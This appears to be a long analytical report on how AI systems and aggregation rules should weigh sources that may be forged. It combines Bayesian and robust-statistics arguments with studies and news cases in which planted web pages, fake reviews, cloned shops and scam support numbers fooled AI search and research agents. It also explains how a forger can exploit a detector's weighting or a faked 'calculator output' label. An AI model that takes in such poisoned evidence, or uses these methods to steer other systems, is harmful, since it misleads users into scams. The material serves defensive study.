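Other systems weight a source by how much evidence it produces in the present case. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with three streams of evidence. One examines the whole image, one checks whether facial features fit together, and one looks for changed relationships between these features and traces such as noise. Each stream produces an amount of evidence for "real" and an amount for "fake". The first stream always counts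 in full. The weight of each other stream is a learned constant multiplied by a factor that is 0.5 when the stream has no evidence and approaches 1 as its evidence grows.

The detector works well on fakes from datasets it wasn't trained on. On one such dataset, Celeb-DF-v2, its expected calibration error was 0.014, against 0.029 for the best competitor. Much of this result came from an addition to training that makes the detector less certain when its streams disagree. Without that addition, the error was 3.9 times as high.

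But if a forger can fool one stream completely, that stream produces more evidence and the evidence also gets more weight. Suppose the image stream has 4 units of evidence for "fake" and another stream has 1 unit for "real". If the learned constants are 1, the second stream's weight is 0.73 and the probability of a fake is 0.74. If the forger raises the second stream's evidence to 20 units, its weight rises to almost 1 and the probability of a fake falls to 0.19. The detector's uncertainty estimate also falls, from 0.30 to 0.08, although the streams now disagree more.

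The disagreement training might prevent such extreme evidence on familiar kinds of fakes. Farooq and colleagues tested new forgery methods and damage such as blur and compression, but not a forger who targets the weights. If a system sets its weights from past cases, a sudden rise in a source's confidence doesn't raise that source's weight.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of weight in *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*. They discount each source using the geometric mean of its reliability on training data and its commitment, the share of its belief assigned to anything more specific than "don't know". Across eight datasets, accuracy was 87.02% with no discounting, 87.28% with reliability alone, 86.65% with commitment alone and 87.34% with both. The differences are small, but using commitment alone was slightly worse than not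 discounting at all, even with no adversary present.

### Which cues do language models use?

A language model that reads several documents does not assign an explicit weight to each source, so researchers infer the weights by changing one cue at a time. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. They attributed each fact to an invented source and measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

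This ranking is a reasonable default, but it comes close to giving each type of source one fixed weight in every context. Schuster and colleagues accept that the ranking won't suit every topic. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although he was an individual and *Pravda* was an institution. One of their tests varied how well the source fitted the question by comparing a newspaper from the right town with one from elsewhere. Most models preferred the local paper, but only slightly.

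Repetition overrode the ranking. When a table from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, and the average shift was 30 percentage points. When a single table was attributed to two different accounts, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Fine-tuning one small model and adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

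*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) studied how models respond when a tool or a user suggests an answer, using more than ten million trials across twelve models and eight kinds of problem. On arithmetic, all nine models tested accepted a wrong answer more often from a tool than from a user. The tool's name made little difference. Changing the user's wording from "I believe the answer is" to "my calculator showed", an unverified claim, raised acceptance in every model, with a median difference of 18 percentage points.

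The models also gave too little weight to their prior odds. A Bayesian update keeps the existing log-odds between two answers in full, but these models kept only a fraction, from 0.20 to 0.65, and less when the suggestion came from a tool. For example, if a model's odds for its own answer are 55 to 1 and it keeps 0.3 of its log-odds, those odds shrink to 3.3 to 1 before the suggestion is counted.

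Repeating a message exactly had little effect, unlike in the tests by Schuster and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and formats, so a result about repetition in one setting may not hold in another.

The answers a model already tends to give still affect which suggestions it accepts. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of wrong answers that matched its own most common mistake, but only 6% of comparable wrong answers that did not match it. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model therefore does more harm than an equally unreliable source that makes different ones.

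It follows that the right weight also depends on who receives the report. Kawada and Kellis calculate how reliable a source must be before consulting it improves a model's accuracy:

minimum reliability = (G − W)/(C − W)

On problems that models solved 76% of the time alone, a wrong but close suggestion cut their accuracy to 22%. If a correct suggestion would raise it to 95%, a source must be right more than 74% of the time for consulting it to improve accuracy. On problems the models almost never solved alone, a wrong but close suggestion raised accuracy from 0.4% to 16%, so even a source that was always wrong in this way would help. A rule based only on the source therefore can't be best in both cases.

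Being able to check a suggestion may not affect whether a model uses it. In one test, the suggestions were solutions to logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to judge it, but adopted them all when they appeared as suggestions.

Position and recency matter in some tasks. *What Gets Cited* (2026), an industry study with 252,000 trials on six models, found that topic match, price, recency and position had the most influence on which page a model cited, ahead of signs of trustworthiness. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), likewise found relevance and position to be the most robust factors. It describes experiments in which models often favoured text that matched the question over text with scientific references or a neutral tone. Style can matter too. In earlier work cited by *MillStone* (2025),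 adding statistics and quotations moved a page up in AI-powered search. A model may cite a page without believing it, however. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether research agents adopted a document's false conclusion, and found that the document's authority and style mattered but its search rank hardly did.

A model's explanation of its choice is a poor guide to which cues it used. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), 38% of the references to authority in eight models' explanations were to citation counts and 14% were to recency. But *The Silent Judge* (2025) added false labels to texts that models were comparing, and the explanations never mentioned them, even though labels about how recent a text was shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing by 16%.

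### Thin records, changing sources and false contexts

Dividing a source's record by context leaves fewer cases for estimating its reliability in each one. If a site has been right in eight of ten past answers about safety, a 95% confidence interval for its reliability on that topic runs from 0.49 to 0.94. If the site is equally reliable on true and false claims, that interval corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 1, which is no evidence either way, to 16.

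A common remedy is to start from the source's overall record and move away from it as cases on a topic accumulate. Suppose the assistant counts the site's overall reliability of 0.79 as ten past answers on each new topic. After three correct answers out of three, the estimate for that topic is 10.9/13, or 0.84, rather than 1. After 98 out of 100 it is 0.96, and by then the overall record has little influence.

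A source's reliability can also change over time. If a site that was right in 98 of 100 answers stops updating its pages and its accuracy falls to 70%, its overall accuracy after another 50 answers is still 89%. Using only the latest 50 answers would give the correct 70%, but with a wider margin of error. Moving a system to a new subject can cause a similar problem. Kawada and Kellis found that about half or more of the variation in how models weighed evidence came from particular combinations of model and subject, so a weight measured on arithmetic may be wrong for genetics.

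An attacker can fake the context that determines a source's weight. Suppose an assistant gives a likelihood ratio of 49 to pages that look like official company sites and 1.5 to everything else. A fraudster who makes a page look official raises the assistant's confidence in a false number from 0.60 to 0.98. If all pages had the same weight, the assistant's confidence would have been only 0.79. Context-dependent weights improve accuracy when the signals of context are genuine, but they also give an attacker more to gain from faking those signals.

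Kawada and Kellis make a similar argument about labels such as "calculator output". If a model judges origin only from the text it reads, anyone who can write that text can add the label and gain the extra trust. They suggest that tools attach a cryptographic code to their output, so that software outside the conversation can verify the code with a key the writer doesn't have. The code proves where the output came from, but a genuine tool can still pass on a false number.

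## How much can a report count if it may be fabricated?

The likelihood ratio of 47.5 for a page that lists the support-line number allows only for honest mistakes, but a fraudster may have written the page. Suppose the page is compromised with probability c, meaning that an adversary chooses what it reports, and that a compromised page lists the number whether or not it is genuine. The page then lists a genuine number with probability (1 − c) × 0.95 + c and a false one with probability (1 − c) × 0.02 + c, so its likelihood ratio is

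[(1 − c) × 0.95 + c] / [(1 − c) × 0.02 + c]

At c = 0.1, the ratio is 0.955/0.118, or 8.1. Starting from even odds, the page now justifies a confidence of 0.89 instead of 0.979. A c of only 0.01 still cuts the ratio to 32.

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below c, so the ratio is at most 1/c. When c = 0.1, even a page that is never wrong unless compromised has a ratio of only 10. The assistant needs odds of 99 to 1 before it gives out a number, so if it starts from even odds, it can't rely on any single page that has more than about a 1% chance of being compromised, however accurate the page would otherwise be.

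The formula slightly overstates how much a report can count, because a fraudster has no reason to promote the real support line. If compromised pages list only false numbers, the ratio at c = 0.1 is 0.855/0.118, or 7.2, and the limit is (1 − c)/c, or 9.

### Three pages, one adversary

With several pages, the result depends on who could have forged them. If each of three pages is compromised independently with probability 0.1, their ratios multiply to 8.1 × 8.1 × 8.1, or about 530. If instead one adversary controls either all three or none, the ratio is

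[0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1] / [0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1] = 8.7

| Pages that all list the number | No forgery | Each compromised separately | One adversary controls all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2,256 | 65.5 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 107,000 | 530 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 6.4 |

If no single fraudster could have reached both of two pages, they are stronger evidence than any number of pages that one fraudster could have written. Suppose the assistant already has ten pages under one possible adversary. An eleventh page multiplies the odds by 8.1 if it is outside that adversary's reach, but lowers them slightly if it is within it. Innocent copying also makes pages agree, but an adversary chooses which answer they agree on.

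The ratio in the last column peaks at two pages and then falls, reaching 1.7 at 50 pages. Honest pages sometimes leave out a genuine number, so when many pages all list it, they start to look like the work of one person.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in cases of hidden failure rather than fraud. In one example, a laboratory tests whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and each test is wrong 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred has a contaminant that makes the test positive 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin. The probability that the pot is British peaks at 0.95 after five positive tests in a row, then falls to 0.62 after twenty.

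Gunn and colleagues applied the same calculation to police line-ups, using measured error rates for eyewitnesses. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had found guilty.

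A page that disagrees can therefore strengthen the case. If two of the three pages list the number and one leaves it out, the all-or-none adversary can't have produced them, and the ratio is 115 rather than 8.7. But a fraudster who learns how the assistant reasons can leave the number off one page. If the assistant expects a fraudster to do this with a randomly chosen page, the ratio for two listings out of three drops to 2.2, so the ratio is only reliable if the assistant predicts the forger's behavior well.

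### Unreliable instruments

Philosophers of science have studied the same problem with unreliable instruments instead of forged pages. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann model an instrument that is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and gives a positive result with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. A compromised page corresponds to an unreliable instrument with a = 1. If the page is always right when it isn't compromised, its likelihood ratio is 1/c, where c is the probability that it is compromised.

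When a, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive result, is small, a hypothesis can gain more support from one instrument than from several independent ones (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001). Suppose each instrument is reliable with probability 0.3 and a is 0.1. Two positive results from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of 44, compared with 28 for one positive result from each of two instruments. An unreliable instrument would rarely come up positive twice, so the second result is evidence that the instrument works. This exception doesn't apply to forgery, because a compromised page supports the false number every time, so repetition gives no reason to trust it.

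Bovens and Hartmann consider another strategy, calibration, which here means testing the instrument on something already known. Calibration, too, is weaker against an adversary than against a faulty instrument, because a fraudster's directory can be right about every number except one.

Agreement among reports doesn't guarantee that they are true either. According to *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, impossibility results from Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) strongly suggest that no useful probabilistic measure of how well reports fit together can ensure that better-fitting reports are more likely to be true.

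### True but selected evidence

An advocate can mislead without forging anything by choosing which true reports to show. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests on a product that doesn't work, and each test has a 5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the company can then publish one success without mentioning the other tests.

If a working product passes each test 80% of the time and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time, one success in a single planned test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. If someone runs ten tests and reports only a success, the ratio is only about 1/0.40 = 2.5. If the other nine tests failed, the full record would favour "doesn't work" by about 77,000 to 1. Selection also weakens the evidence for the support line if someone searches ten independent directories and sends the assistant only one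 that lists the number. The ratio falls from 47.5 to 5.5, although the directory is real and the sender quoted it correctly.

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a sceptical audience can defeat this kind of selection. Suppose companies score from 0 to 10 on the tests, all scores are equally common, and a company can prove its score or stay silent but can't lie. If customers assumed that silent companies were average, at 5, every company scoring 6 or more would publish. The rest would average 2.5, so those scoring 3 or more would publish too. This continues until only companies with a score of 0 stay silent, so customers can treat silence as a score of 0.

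The argument fails if the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to hide. If half the companies never ran the tests and their products are average, companies with scores from 0 to 4 can hide among them. The silent companies then average about 4.1, so a company that scored 0 gains a lot by saying nothing. The argument also fails if publishing is expensive or the audience is too trusting. An assistant that reads the web usually faces the first problem, because it rarely knows how many tests or directories somebody left out. It can do better if a competitor has a reason to publish what the advocate omitted.

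In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle true fragments selected to suggest an unproven rumour. Their system checked the fragments against source records and never presented the rumour as fact. In one case about a siege in Sydney, the posts mentioned hostages in a café and separately gave a count of 13 people. The model concluded there were 13 hostages.

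Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of 1,090 rumours from six news events. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted, and also when another model reviewed the posts and the agents' reports. Voting could hardly help much, since all five agents had read the same posts. In this dataset a rumour is a claim that was unverified when it spread, so some may have been true. Hu and colleagues therefore measured how often models accept more than the evidence establishes.

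The assistant needs the likelihood ratio of the whole selection of posts, because checking each one separately can't solve this problem. That ratio is close to 1 if somebody could have put together an equally persuasive set of true posts for a false rumour.

### Averages, medians and one forged report

The forgery cap requires a value for c. Robust rules work without one by limiting how far any one report can move the result. Suppose four honest models put the probability that the telephone number is genuine at 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and an adversary adds a fifth report.

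| Rule | Four honest reports | With a forged 0.999 | With a forged 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Geometric pool | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Multiplied odds | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest report | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Median | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A single forged report can push the multiplied odds or the geometric pool as close to certainty as the adversary wants. One report out of five can move the average by at most 0.2. The median hardly moves, because it depends on the order of the reports and not on how extreme they are.

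Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to fabricated reports by its breakdown point, the smallest share of reports that an adversary must control to push the result as far as they like. For an average of unbounded quantities, such as distances or log-odds, one report is enough. For a trimmed mean, the adversary needs more reports than the rule discards at each end, and for the median, about half of all reports.

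As long as most reports are honest, the median is within the range of the honest ones. If it were above or below all of them, at least half the reports would have to be forged. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for recommended security actions. It also tests a stricter rule that moves every report to within 0.05 of the system's own estimate before averaging. The reports then can't shift the result by more than 0.05 even if all of them are forged, but the same limit applies to honest evidence, however much there is.

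An adversary can do damage well before reaching the breakdown point, by pulling the median towards one end of the honest range. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested this with ten agents, some of which always reported a low probability so that the system would miss positive cases. The median missed 12.4% of positive cases with no adversaries, 27.6% with three and 92.6% with five. In the same conditions, the trimmed mean missed 13.0%, 31.4% and 84.5%, and a method that learned each agent's weight from experience missed 8.7%, 18.0% and 64.6%. Using track records therefore helped, but the method still failed once half the agents were adversarial.

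Robust rules can also fail without an adversary. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), auditors collect figures from several sources on how differently a model treats two groups. The honest figures varied so much that their median differed from the figure for the pooled data. With no adversary, auditors using the median declared the model fair in 60% of audits on one dataset and 35% on another. Changing how much the trimmed mean discarded didn't solve the problem.

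The median's main weakness is that it ignores a single outlying report even when that report is right. Suppose four models use an old directory and report 0.2, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, while the fifth uses the manufacturer's latest records and reports 0.999. The five numbers are the same as before, so the median is still 0.25, even though the report of 0.999 is now the one worth following.

The right combined confidence depends on c, the probability that the dissenting source is compromised, which a forgery cap takes into account and the median does not. Suppose the other four reports are honest and independent and the prior is even. If c is 0.1, the fifth report can raise the combined confidence to at most 0.08. If c is 0.001, the same report can raise it to 0.82.

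### What any rule can guarantee

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies how well a rule for combining reports can do when nobody knows the prior or how the sources' evidence is related. It compares each rule with an omniscient expert who knows both and also sees all the evidence behind the reports. The rule's regret is its expected squared error minus the expert's, in the worst situation that the assumptions allow. The model assumes that all the sources are honest.

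If any situation is possible, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and the assistant can guarantee 0.25 by always answering 0.5. For example, suppose two people each see a different fair coin, and the claim is that the coins show different faces. Each person can only report a probability of 0.5, although together they know the answer.

Two reports are enough for a much better guarantee if there are restrictions on how the sources' evidence is related. Suppose one source knows everything the other knows and possibly more, but the assistant can't tell which source that is. A plain average then has a regret of 0.0625, while the best possible rule has a regret of 0.0225. That rule is a weighted average that gives a report of x a weight of 1/[x(1 − x)], so reports near 0 or 1 count more. If the reports are more than 0.4 apart, it uses the square root of that weight. If the two sources instead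 have conditionally independent evidence, the assistant can use the average report as its guess for the prior, multiply the odds from the two reports, and divide by the prior odds. This has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can go below 0.0225. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the weighted average gives 0.57 and the rule for independent evidence gives 0.58.

The guarantee gets worse as the number of independent sources grows, and it approaches 0.25 again. Arieli and colleagues explain this with two possible worlds. In one, the prior is 0.5 and the claim is true, and in the other, the prior is 0.7 and the claim is false. They choose the sources' evidence so that in both worlds about three quarters of the sources report 0.75 and the rest report 0.25. Nobody can distinguish the worlds using only the reports, however many there are, but an expert who knows the prior can. An assistant with many honest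 sources may therefore gain more from finding out how common genuine numbers are than from asking another source.

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, add adversarial sources that know the truth, see the honest reports and coordinate their answers. All reports are yes or no. The honest sources are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way. The benchmark is now an expert who sees only the honest reports and knows how they arise.

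The best rule depends on the error measure. For absolute error, it is the trimmed mean. If k of n sources are adversarial, this rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With ten sources, two of them adversarial, seven votes for "genuine" give 5/6, or 0.83, and eight give 1. For squared error, the best rule also rises linearly between k and n − k votes, but it never reaches 0 or 1.

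The regret for absolute error has a simple form. If each honest source is wrong with probability e and the adversaries' share is γ, the regret is

e × (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

The table applies both results to sources that are right 90% of the time about genuine and false numbers alike, with an even prior.

| Share of adversaries | Regret for absolute error | Highest probability the squared-error rule gives |
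|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.113 | 0.888 |
| 20% | 0.133 | 0.867 |
| 30% | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 40% | 0.300 | 0.700 |

These figures are the same for ten sources and for a thousand. If the adversaries' share stays the same, adding sources doesn't help in the worst case, because the honest ones may all be wrong together. Once that share passes 44% in this example, the best rule for absolute error ignores the reports and gives a fixed answer.

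The last column shows how cautious a worst-case rule is. If a fifth of the sources may be adversarial, a thousand unanimous reports give a probability of only 0.867, so the support-line assistant would never give out a number. Three separately controlled pages justified far more confidence, but only because the calculation assumed that their honest mistakes were independent.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers with added adversaries. When the adversaries always opposed the honest majority, the squared-error rule did best and majority voting was close behind. Averaging got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When a few adversaries answered at random, averaging did better than the worst-case rule, which was too cautious.

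The trimmed mean also needs a value for k. If ten of 100 sources are adversarial and the assistant allows for only five, its regret in the same example rises from 0.113 to 0.156. The squared-error rule needs the prior and the sources' accuracy as well. Guo and Kong prove that, without any of these figures, nothing beats answering 0.5 every time, even if there are no adversaries.

### Extensions from 2026

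Later work relaxes some of these assumptions, though mostly for honest sources. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, consider sources whose evidence concerns hidden conditions that make an event more or less likely without settling it. A weather forecaster, for instance, sees air pressure and humidity rather than tomorrow's rain. For two conditionally independent sources, a weighted sum of log-odds has a regret of 0.0255, and no rule can have a regret below 0.0234. The earlier rules they tested all had regrets above 0.03 in this setting. If the sources' evidence can be related in any way, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee is still 0.25.

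*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (2026) covers sources that each report the median of their beliefs about an unknown number between 0 and 1. If the n sources' information overlaps, rather than fitting together like the two coins, the rule with the best worst-case performance starts at 0.5 and moves 1/n of the way to the average report. With ten sources it moves only a tenth of the way, so the rule is again more cautious when there are more sources.

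Calibration sometimes makes reports more informative together than separately. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two calibrated weather forecasters and three periods of equal length. One forecaster gives chances of rain of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the other gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Because the second forecaster is calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first period. The first forecaster says 1/3 in both the first and second periods, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. That leaves no rain in the second period, so the correct probability there is 0, although both forecasters say 1/3.

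This inference is only as reliable as the calibration behind it. A compromised source can build a record of calibrated reports, then mislead on the one question that matters to the adversary.

### Sources that know the rule

Suppose one source is honest only 42% of the time. A rule that adds log-odds would give this source a negative weight and treat its "yes" as evidence for "no". That works for a source with a faulty sensor, but a malicious source that knows the rule can tell the truth to make the assistant believe the opposite.

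*Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information* (Wang, Muller and Sun) starts from the probability that a source is honest, rather than the probability that its report is correct. In its model, honest sources always report the truth, and malicious ones know the decision rule and report whatever serves them best. The paper looks for the rule that guarantees the highest chance of a correct decision, whatever the malicious sources do.

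No rule can be safe in every case. Sources A, B and C can give the same reports whether A is honest and the other two are malicious, or A is malicious and the other two are honest. Any answer a rule gives will be wrong in one of these cases. Wang and colleagues propose a rule that picks the answer backed by the most probable account of which sources are honest.

For example, suppose A, B and C are independently honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A reports that the telephone number is genuine, and B and C report that it is false. The probability that only A is honest is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096, and the probability that only B and C are honest is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The rule therefore accepts A's report over the majority's. It guarantees a correct decision with probability 0.80, compared with 0.788 for majority voting. When the sources' honesty is independent, no rule has a better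 guarantee. Sources that are more likely malicious than honest get no weight, because a negative weight would let them steer the decision.

Collusion makes the problem harder. If one person may run several accounts, learning that one account is malicious makes it more likely that the others are too. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. In one of their examples, choosing the most probable explanation guarantees a correct decision only 50% of the time, while always following one particular source guarantees 60%. They don't address how to estimate the probability that each group of sources is honest.

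All of these methods need an estimate of how likely forgery is. The formula for a single page needs c, the trimmed mean needs k, and the most-probable-explanation rule needs a probability of honesty for every source. Some retrieval defences instead certify that an answer withstands a fixed number of forged passages, but someone still has to choose that number.

It is hard to show that c is small. If the assistant's developers check 100 random pages and find no forgeries, c could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would cap the likelihood ratio of one page at about 33. They would need about 300 clean pages to be equally confident that c is below 1%, where a single page could justify giving out a number.

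The value of c also changes once the assistant relies on it. Forgers have more reason to fake pages that the assistant trusts, so a low forgery rate measured before it began trusting them may soon be out of date.

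## How do AI systems respond to fabricated evidence?

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. He ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Google's Gemini also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

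The article deserved almost no weight. Its likelihood ratio was close to 1, because anyone who wanted to be known as the champion could publish the same page without winning anything. But there was hardly any other evidence to weigh against it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google recorded practically no search interest in the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

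A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, then published an article that ranked her first in a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects his claim carried more weight by then because a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the system counted the BBC's correction as further support for the claim.

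Google later updated its spam policy to explicitly ban manipulating AI search answers. India TV reports that Google presents this as a clarification of existing rules.

### Fake products, shops and support lines

In March 2026, investigators for a Chinese television report on consumer protection invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations for health bracelets (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*). Researchers use the term "poisoning" for placing false material where an AI system will retrieve it as evidence.

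Criminals do the same with customer support numbers. Gizmodo describes a report by the security company Aurascape, which found scammers' phone numbers in answers that Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave to people looking for customer service.

Chatbots also recommend fake shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The risky sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that Ask Silver,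 a scam-checking service, found clones of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's shopping results.

These cases show that fabricated pages can reach users through AI answers, but not how often, because nobody reports on the fake articles that no chatbot picked up. Podqi's percentages depend on the questions it chose. Questions about smaller brands and regional sites produced risky answers more often, so an ordinary shopper's risk could be quite different. Repeating a question can also change the answer. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, but about half of the suggested brands changed when it asked the same question twice.

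Errors caused by fabricated evidence are also hard to tell from ordinary errors. In Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a marketing agency's test that did not involve planted pages, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a telephone number in 97% to 99% of cases, and more than a third of the numbers were wrong. Willison (2024) describes a man who asked Meta's chatbot whether a number he had found was a Facebook support line. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison calls this answer a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. To show that a false page caused a wrong answer, someone has to ask the same question with and without that page.

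### One false article in an invented web

Shah and Ozgur (2026) ran that comparison in *Synthetic Web*. They had GPT-5 write four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, companies and court cases that don't exist. No model could have learned the answers in training, and Shah and Ozgur also dropped any question that GPT-5 got right in at least two of four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

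An agent (a model that can use tools) could search this small web and open articles for up to 100 rounds. Each search returned ten results. Six models answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a single false article at the top of their first search results, just above the true articles.

| Model | Accuracy without the false article (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Share of correct answers lost |
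|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The two smallest models could not do the task, so their results don't show how false evidence affects a model. With false evidence, the other four lost most of their correct answers but searched only slightly more. GPT-5, for example, made 6.61 tool calls per question instead of 6.45. The four models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, so calibration error and Brier score got worse for all of them.

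One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles on different sites gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. A false article gave $8.7 million and cited a study that didn't exist. GPT-4o ran one search, read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

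Even a crude calculation would have done better. Suppose the two figures start out equally likely and each article is independently right only 70% of the time. If four articles give the correct figure and one gives the other, the odds in favor of the correct figure are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.93.

This calculation assumes that the four articles are independent. The false article challenged that assumption by claiming that the $2.5 million figure came from an early draft of the law and that other writers had got it wrong. If that were true, the four articles would all trace back to the same source and count as little more than one. An agent could have tested the claim, because one of the articles quoted the government's enforcement guidance and another covered a court case, and neither the guidance nor a court would normally rely on an abandoned draft.

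People using the same search tool did far better, answering 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was only 50 questions from one world, so the 95% confidence interval for the 93% figure is about 82% to 97%, still far above GPT-5's 18%. The people knew that the world was invented and that some articles might be plausible but false. The models were also prompted to be sceptical and to compare several sources, so a missing warning doesn't explain their failure. Shah and Ozgur treat the human result only as a check that the questions are answerable.

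Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high search rank as a sign of truth. They didn't test this, because they always put the false article first. The article also gave precise figures and disputed the correct answer, which might have made it just as persuasive lower in the results. In Zhu and colleagues' test, search rank had little effect. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones could behave differently.

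### Ten newer agents and a fake brand

Bi and colleagues tested newer models on shopping questions. They collected 72,039 real web pages covering eight kinds of product, then added 770 false pages promoting 154 invented brands, about five pages per brand. An agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds before it had to recommend something.

The false pages came in three versions with the same brand and central claim. The first only asserted the claim, as a personal post might. The second worked it into an ordinary buying guide, ranking or review. The third added apparent supporting evidence, such as ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. The number of false pages stayed the same, so any difference between versions came from how they presented the claim.

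The table shows how often each agent endorsed a fake brand after seeing one of these pages. Even a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" counted as an endorsement. Each agent ran separately with a standard prompt and with a cautious one that warned about poisoning.

| Agent | Bare claim, standard prompt (%) | Bare claim, cautious prompt (%) | Apparent corroboration, standard prompt (%) | Apparent corroboration, cautious prompt (%) |
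|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 17.2 | 51.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 35.9 | 18.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 60.9 | 39.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 | 54.7 | 65.1 | 46.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8 | 29.7 | 40.3 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6 | 25.0 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7 | 35.5 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
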